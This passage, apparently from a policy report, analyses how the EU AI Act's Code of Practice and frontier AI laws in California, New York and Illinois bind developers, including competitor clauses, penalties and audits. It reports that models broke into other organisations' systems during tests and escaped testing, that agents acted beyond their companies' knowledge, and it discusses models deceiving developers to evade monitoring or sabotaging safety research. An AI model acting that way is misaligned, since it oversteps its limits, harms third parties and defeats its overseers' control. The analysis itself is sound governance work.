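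The last is what a breach costs compared with what it earns. A maximum fine deters little if detection is unlikely, as it is for safeguards that outsiders can't observe, such as monitoring inside the company. The gains from relaxing safety requirements also grow with a developer's revenue, while a fixed maximum of $1 million does not. A fine set as a share of revenue would grow too, and an order to take a model off the market would cost a developer most when the model was earning most.

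## The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and its maximum fines rise with the company's revenue. The Act's strictest duties for these models concern systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of them. The Act describes those duties in a few lines, and a voluntary code of practice gives the detail. The code also contains most of the provisions that allow a rival's model to change what a developer has to do.

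### Which models the Act covers

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in less than twelve days, so companies at the frontier pass the threshold easily.

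A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power if its abilities or number of users give it a comparable impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

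The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model at the frontier in 2025 could be far behind it by 2027. Its developer might then argue that the duties no longer apply, although the model would be just as dangerous. The Act's presumption based on computing power makes that argument harder, because the developer would have to persuade the Commission.

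The Act imposes the same duties on most of the rivals to whom a developer could lose European sales. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An amending law in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. The duties for general-purpose models and the power to fine their developers were due to start earlier, and both now apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

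### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets four duties. A developer must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards a developer must use.

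Independent experts drafted a code to fill in the details of these duties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The signatory reassesses the framework at least once a year and records how and why it makes any change. When it releases a model, it also sends the office a Model Report justifying the release.

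### How a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable

A signatory first identifies the risks from its model. It must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory tests the model, works out how each risk could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

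For each of the four risks, the signatory must then define risk tiers, which resemble capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In its framework, the signatory describes in broad terms the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will reach a higher tier.

The signatory also writes its own acceptance criteria. These explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why that method ensures the risks are acceptable.

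When a developer applies the criteria, it must add a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins when novices using the model complete 50% of the steps in a laboratory test, and the developer measures 42%. If such tests have usually understated models' ability by about 10 percentage points, the true figure is probably nearer 52%, and a sensible margin would put the model in the tier. Samwald and colleagues ask for an "appropriate" margin, without giving numbers. It should allow for later improvements in the model, abilities the tests missed, and users getting around the safeguards.

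Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. If necessary, it must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The measure makes no exception for a developer whose rivals proceed despite unacceptable risks.

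Anthropic signed the Code, and it has said in its own policy since February 2026 that it cannot commit unilaterally to following its recommendations for the industry. The two positions may be compatible, because Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Letting signatories set their own criteria is also the main weakness of Measure 4.2 as a common rule, because one signatory could stop while another facing the same danger went ahead under looser criteria.

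A signatory could also relax its safety requirements by redrawing its risk tiers. This would be harder than under an obligation it had written entirely itself, because it would have to explain the change to the AI Office and show that the new tiers still kept the risk acceptable. The Code sets the same procedure for all signatories, but how similar their safeguards are will depend on which explanations the office accepts.

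### The state-of-the-art standard

The framework, the model evaluations and the methods for modelling and estimating risk must all be at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues define state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available at the time.

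A signatory's obligations therefore depend partly on what its rivals do, but rivals mostly raise them. If one developer invents a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, the others have to match it. If a developer later stops using the test, the state of the art does not fall, because the better method is still known. Accepted practice could slip if the whole industry became careless, but published research would still support the higher standard.

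The standard for safeguards such as filters and monitoring is looser. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. A developer can meet this standard with best practice, the state of the art or something newer, although the introductory text says the state of the art will often be necessary. A developer that wants to save computing power therefore has more room to cut back on filters than on tests.

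### Can a rival's model be the reference?

A signatory has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Appendix 2 doesn't require the reference to be the signatory's own, so a rival's model can qualify, subject to three conditions.

First, the model must have been on the market before 10 July 2025, or have passed the full assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. Second, the signatory must have enough information about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

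Most rivals' closed models can't serve as the reference because a developer rarely has enough information about them. The Code assumes a developer knows enough about its own models, and about any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A developer could try to argue that it knows enough about a rival's closed model, since Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to widen their safety margin when they lack information about the reference. That argument would be much easier to make for an open-weight model with thorough documentation.

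Next, the signatory compares the two models. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, although the signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. A developer therefore can't claim that its model is similarly safe if it matches a well-protected rival's scores but leaves out the rival's filters.

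A model that advances the frontier will usually fail on the benchmarks, so the provision is more useful for a cheaper version of an existing model or for a company that is catching up.

| Duty | What the signatory may skip if its model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators before release | The outside tests for that risk; its own tests remain compulsory |
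| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The access for that risk |
| Updating the Model Report every six months | The regular update, if the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified |
| Publishing summaries | The summary of the Model Report, and the summary of the framework if all the signatory's models qualify |

The first exemption could help a developer most in a race. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so skipping the outside tests might save about four weeks, or less if outside and internal teams would have tested at the same time. The signatory still needs risk tiers, an acceptance decision, safeguards and incident reports, and must justify the comparison in its Model Report.

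Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, Appendix 2 requires the rival's model to be safe, so a rival's careless release should not help a signatory. Older models are a partial exception. An open-weight model from early 2025 can meet the first condition even though nobody assessed it under the Code. If it were dangerous, only the "reasonable grounds" condition would exclude it.

If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That is a long time in an industry where a new frontier model can appear within weeks.

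### When a better open-weight model exists

Commitment 6, on security, requires signatories to protect a model's weights against insiders and outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. But a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so a rival's release can remove all of these duties.

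The exemption makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the free model can come from any developer in any country, even one that has not signed the Code, assessed the model or given it safeguards. A single careless release could therefore lift the security duties for every weaker model, and a waiver like this can restore developers' incentive to relax their requirements.

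The exemption does not apply to frontier developers as long as their models are better than the best open-weight one. Developers whose models are slightly worse than that one are exempt, though most would still guard their weights for commercial reasons. The word "inferior" could also be hard to apply, since a model might be weaker overall than the open one but better at finding flaws in software. Samwald and colleagues do not explain how to compare two such models. A developer that relied on the exemption would still have the Act's own duty of adequate cybersecurity, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of meeting it.

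### Risk compared with what?

The Code does not set a fixed reference year, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds do. Its descriptions of the risks of weapons and cyberattacks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". If a rival's unprotected model has already lowered those barriers, a signatory could argue that its own model hardly lowers them further. It could support this with a market analysis of other models' capabilities, which the Code lists as a way to gather information about a risk.

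However, the Code requires signatories to assess risks "stemming from the model". If an attacker uses a model to make a weapon, the harm stems from that model even if another would have worked just as well. On this reading, a developer cannot justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a careless rival.

The wording allows both interpretations, and the Code does not explicitly forbid a competitor clause in a signatory's acceptance criteria. The AI Office could reject such a clause as a poor justification. If it accepted one, the signatory's risk estimate would take into account marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose. The duty not to proceed could then weaken whenever a rival relaxed its safety requirements.

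### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in the summer of 2025, so it took on the same safety commitments as the full signatories but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

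Refusing to sign the Code does not release Meta from Article 55. A non-signatory must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested comparing the developer's own measures with those in the Code, and warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

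In practice, the Code is a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The duty not to proceed may be the hardest to apply to them, because it is written in the Code but not in Article 55. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that under the Act itself developers may not continue developing, releasing or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026). If the Commission can defend that reading, non-signatories have nearly the same duty as signatories. A company that refused to sign might challenge the reading in court.

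### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Days earlier, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to her article *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

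The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models about preventing theft of model weights, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. If the information is insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

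The EU has asked dozens of companies for information, a step that comes before any formal investigation (Boursorama, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). The requests followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

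All the companies had answered by November, but the Commission was not satisfied with what it knew about the incidents. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

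Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that investigations are possible later. No fine or order to withdraw a model appears to have followed by early December.

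The incidents also exposed doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But the Code covers development before release, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. If the exemption applies, a developer could relax its safeguards during internal development without breaking the Act, even though rivals also race at that stage.

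### What a breach would cost

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, the maximum is about eleven days' turnover.

If the chance of being caught is one in four and the Commission always imposes the maximum fine, the expected fine is a little under three days' revenue. A developer would then gain financially from relaxing its safety requirements if doing so raised its annual profit by even 1% of turnover, which is more than three and a half days' revenue.

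An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer far more than the maximum fine. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of that from one model, the maximum fine equals about 55 days of its EU revenue, and any longer withdrawal would cost more. Companies have good reason to fear such an order, but the Commission may be reluctant to issue one because it would also hurt European customers, and the Commission's spokesman spoke of the power only for extreme cases.

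Detection is probably the weaker part of the threat of enforcement. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

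## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois demand less of AI developers than Europe does. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, and the companies that signed its code must stop if they judge a risk unacceptable. The three states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but each developer decides what its framework requires. The state laws share most of their definitions and structure, which California wrote, and a law-firm briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes them as one regulatory template.

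### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He signed a less strict successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text, listed in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves most duties and all civil penalties for these large developers.

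The duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

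One exclusion from this definition bears directly on marginal risk. A developer need not count information from its model if the public can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion covers instructions that also appear in a library book, but not instructions that are otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

That blocks the simplest marginal-risk argument but not every version of it. If someone posts the rival chatbot's answer on a website, the source is arguably the website rather than a model. A developer could also argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to a disaster that a rival's model would have made possible anyway. A court would have to settle both points.

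California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no standard for how good the approach must be.

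The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

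Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

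The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law gives the attorney general no power to stop a release or order a company to withdraw a model.

### Competitor clauses under SB 53

SB 53 does not forbid developers from putting a competitor clause in their frameworks. Such a clause would fit naturally under the law's requirement that a framework cover "any criteria that trigger updates", since a rival's release of an unprotected model could be one of those criteria.

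Using the clause would also be lawful, as long as the developer kept to its terms. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release. If that section were part of the framework OpenAI designates under SB 53, OpenAI would be complying if it confirmed the release, assessed the overall risk, acknowledged the change and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If it skipped any of these steps, it would break its own framework and could face a penalty, so SB 53 would turn OpenAI's conditions into legal duties. A court could easily check whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change, but would find it much harder to dispute OpenAI's judgement that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

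A developer whose framework already has a clause letting it lower its requirements to match rivals might not have to justify using it. Using an existing permission may not count as modifying the framework, in which case the 30-day rule would not apply. A developer without such a clause would have to amend its framework and explain why. SB 53 therefore gives companies a small reason to write the permission in advance, although the clause would be public.

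SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the developer can't lawfully delete all of them. Deleting every threshold for one of the dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, such as weapons, may also be unlawful. But a developer could lawfully remove one of several thresholds, or raise one from "helps a novice" to "helps a trained specialist", if it published a justification. The justification doesn't have to be a good one, so it would be enough to say, truthfully, that competitors had dropped their thresholds.

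Under SB 53, a developer that gave a scientific reason for a commercial decision would risk a penalty for making a misleading statement. But the law cannot penalise a developer simply for lowering its safety requirements to match a rival's.

The timing also favours the developer. The 30 days appear to run from the modification, so a company could loosen its framework, release a model under the new version the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general might reply that the published version stays in force until the developer publicly replaces it, and the wording allows either reading.

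Under SB 53, a developer risks a penalty for relaxing its safety requirements secretly but not for doing so openly. The prospect of angering customers, staff or politicians may still deter it from relaxing them openly.

### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first chose a stricter rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the State Senate on 12 June 2025. In a statement on the New York State Senate website (2025), its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared AI without basic safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

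AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the bill as the legislature passed it. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and required them to put appropriate safeguards in place against that risk before deploying a model. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

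A developer could not have avoided this bar by rewriting its own policy, because a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable regardless of what that policy allowed. This is much closer to the common rule that the argument for uniform law assumes.

Even so, rivals' conduct might have influenced the outcome. A developer could have argued that its model did not "create" a risk that a rival's unprotected model had already created, although the bill defined critical harm by what the developer's own model caused or materially enabled. Courts also tend to consider an industry's normal practice when they judge what is reasonable, so the standard might have fallen if every developer had relaxed its safeguards.

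The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill was also narrower than SB 53 in one respect. If another person used the model to do harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became law on 19 December 2025, but an amending act then repealed and replaced its main provisions. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

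| | As the legislature passed it in 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
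| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer describes its own and must follow them |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
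| Court orders to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Absent from the section on violations |

The amendment therefore removed the only rule in the three states that set an external limit on how dangerous a model could be at release. It also dropped the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Without the rule on smaller models, a developer can train a low-cost imitation of a frontier model and stay below the computing threshold, even if the imitation keeps some of the original's dangerous abilities.

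The new text suggests that the legislature made the change to align New York's law with California's. Much of the text copies SB 53 word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, and in its findings the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". Companies that sell across the country benefit from a single set of definitions, and a separate deployment rule in New York would have made the two states' requirements differ. Still, New York lowered its stricter standard to match California's, which resembles the problem that such laws are supposed to solve.

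New York's amended act explicitly penalises developers for failing to comply with their own frameworks. It also requires each framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", which California does not. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will keep a public list of large frontier developers. The office can make rules and require additional reports and publications, but it is not clear that it can set minimum safeguards.

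### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, adds outside verification. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). AI companies supported it, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls strong opposition by the Trump administration to state laws of this kind.

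The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty and the audits begin a year later. From then on, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

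The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bases the audit on its section on frameworks, which requires a developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects as in California and the developer to comply with it. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. If the framework requires two weeks of outside testing before each release and the developer allowed only one, the auditor should report it. But the auditor can't report a lack of outside testing as a deviation if the framework doesn't require any, however dangerous the model is.

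An audit could still constrain a developer that used a competitor clause, because the auditor can read internal records and unredacted documents. The auditor could check whether the developer had confirmed the rival's release before lowering its safeguards. The auditor would find it harder to check the developer's claim to remain "more protective" than the rival, having no right to see the rival's safeguards.

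The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. That seems right for the processes, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. The public and the state receive only a redacted report and a summary.

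According to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, amendments on the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Lawmakers also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

California does not require audits, but in September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These are bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing the measures for doing so.

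This could eventually provide a standard that the developer did not write, which the Illinois audit lacks. A California State Assembly committee, analysing an earlier version, distinguished between auditing a model's compliance with state law and assessing it against an "advanced safety standard". An early draft also gave developers a reason to seek certification. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. The final digest includes neither this presumption nor a duty to hire one of the organisations.

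### What a breach costs

California's maximum penalty is $1 million. The smallest developer that can incur it, with $500 million in annual revenue, earns that much in about seventeen and a half hours, and a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns it in about ten and a half minutes.

From 2028, a developer that breaks its framework could face penalties in all three states, because each law adds to the duties under the others. The combined maximum would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. A $7 million fine would equal about five days' revenue for the smaller of these two companies and a little over an hour's for the larger. Under the EU's limit of 3% of turnover, the maximum fine would be about $15 million for the smaller company and $1.5 billion for the larger.

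Suppose that relaxing a safeguard raises a developer's annual profit by 1% of revenue. The smaller company gains $5 million. If the chance of being caught is one in four, California's expected penalty is at most $250,000 per violation, so the attorney general would need to prove 20 separate violations for the penalties to cancel the gain. For the larger company, the attorney general would need to prove 2,000. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a month without a promised filter could be one violation or thirty. The counting method may affect the total penalty more than the size of the cap does.

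Illinois's audits could make detection much more likely. But even if the auditor were certain to find the breach, the smaller company would pay $1 million in Illinois for a first violation and keep a gain of $5 million. It could also refuse the audit, at a cost of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The penalties in New York's original bill would have had more effect. For a repeated violation, a one-in-four chance of a $30 million penalty is an expected cost of $7.5 million, which is more than the smaller company gains. That penalty would not have deterred the larger company, which gains $500 million, but a court order to stop the release might have.

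Under the current laws, the most damaging consequence of a breach is probably the lawsuit itself, which could expose internal documents and embarrass a company that markets itself as cautious. It would do the least harm to developers whose customers do not care about safety.

### Letting developers write their own obligations

Legislators had good reasons for leaving the content of frameworks to the companies. Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities change quickly, and a legislature that wrote today's tests into law might have to revise them every year. Even the few technical numbers in SB 53, such as its computing threshold, need regular review, so California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. A developer that writes its own framework can also adopt a better safeguard without waiting for anyone's approval.

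Publication also lets outsiders compare the companies and notice when one weakens its policy. Staff who assess these risks can report a breach to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. These measures could be enough in an assurance game, where each company would keep its safety requirements if it trusted its rivals to do the same. But a published framework gives rivals little assurance if the company can change it and wait up to a month to disclose the change.

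The laws should also produce evidence for later rules. California must publish an annual summary of incident reports from 2027. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, and their summaries must include any recommended changes to the law. Scott Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53 after an expert report for the governor strongly emphasised disclosure, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

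Letting developers write their own obligations may also have been the only politically feasible way for these states to pass a law. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and before 2027 New York replaced its bar on dangerous releases.

However, penalizing broken promises encourages companies to promise little. Suppose one framework guarantees 20 days of outside testing for every model and another promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. A developer that allows 15 days of outside testing breaks the first but not the second. Company lawyers will therefore prefer the vaguer wording, and a careful company takes on more legal risk than a careless one. New York's requirement for detail counters this incentive if the state's new office enforces it.

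When developers write their own thresholds, their reports are also harder to use as evidence. Two developers may each report that a model is below their own threshold for biological weapons, even though the models pose very different levels of danger. Legislators who later want to set a legal minimum would first have to work out what each company had measured.

On competitor clauses, the objections are stronger than the defence. Obligations that a company writes for itself mainly deter it from abandoning its safeguards in secret. OpenAI's clause is public and requires the company to announce any use of it, so these laws allow OpenAI to retreat in this way.

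### The four tests

The table applies the four tests for a common rule to the three laws, and to New York's original version for comparison.

| Test | California SB 53 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | New York, as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the relevant rivals? | Large frontier developers; smaller ones have some duties but no civil penalties | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Also developers with low revenue, and some smaller imitations |
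| Does it fix the substance of safeguards? | No, only the subjects of the framework | No, but it demands detail | No, but an auditor checks compliance | Partly, through the bar on unreasonable risk |
| Do requirements fall when a rival relaxes? | Not automatically, but a developer may write this in | As in California | As in California | Perhaps, if a court accepted the argument |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same as New York, with a better chance of detection | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, and a possible court order |

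The current laws do best on coverage, at least where the concern is lost revenue. A company big enough to take many customers from OpenAI or Anthropic will usually have more than $500 million in revenue. Coverage is patchier for influence at the frontier. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a leading model and face no civil penalty under SB 53 for anything it did with the model, because it would become a large frontier developer only in the calendar year after its revenue passed the $500 million limit.

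Of the motives for lowering safety requirements, marginal risk is the hardest for the law to cover, because models below the computing threshold can also have dangerous capabilities. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

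## What developers did once the laws applied

SB 53 lets a developer choose which document becomes its legally binding safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic could have chosen their existing policies, but each wrote a separate document for regulators and kept the older policy as a voluntary one. Their competitor clauses therefore stayed outside the documents the law enforces.

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI published its own legal document in May 2026, after a watchdog had accused it of breaking the law.

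### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to try to regain the lead in AI coding. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released it without the protections that its Preparedness Framework requires against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research.

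Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called its own wording ambiguous. It said the extra protections were needed only if a High model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in the company's tests.

The wording gives each side some support. OpenAI's table of thresholds puts the condition about independent work in the column describing the danger, not the column listing the required safeguards. In another table, OpenAI calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) whenever a model is High in any area. On this reading, the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

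But an appendix allows OpenAI to meet the requirement by showing that a model can't carry out the harmful task by itself. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had complied, if its evidence was good enough. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can work by itself, and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work.

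The safeguards are also required for "large-scale internal deployment", so whether there was a breach might depend on how widely OpenAI's staff used the model, which outsiders can't see.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public can't tell from that response whether the state dismissed the complaint or pursued it.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The complaint also shows how much enforcement depends on outsiders. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves detection to journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who suspects a violation. The Midas Project could compare a published promise with a published safety report, but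 it could not have checked a safeguard that OpenAI applies only inside the company.

xAI's conduct raises a different question, about the duty to explain changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. xAI revised its framework on 30 June 2026, making 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu found no published explanation. In one of the changes, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model may be dishonest in a test with a general promise to judge whether risks are acceptable.

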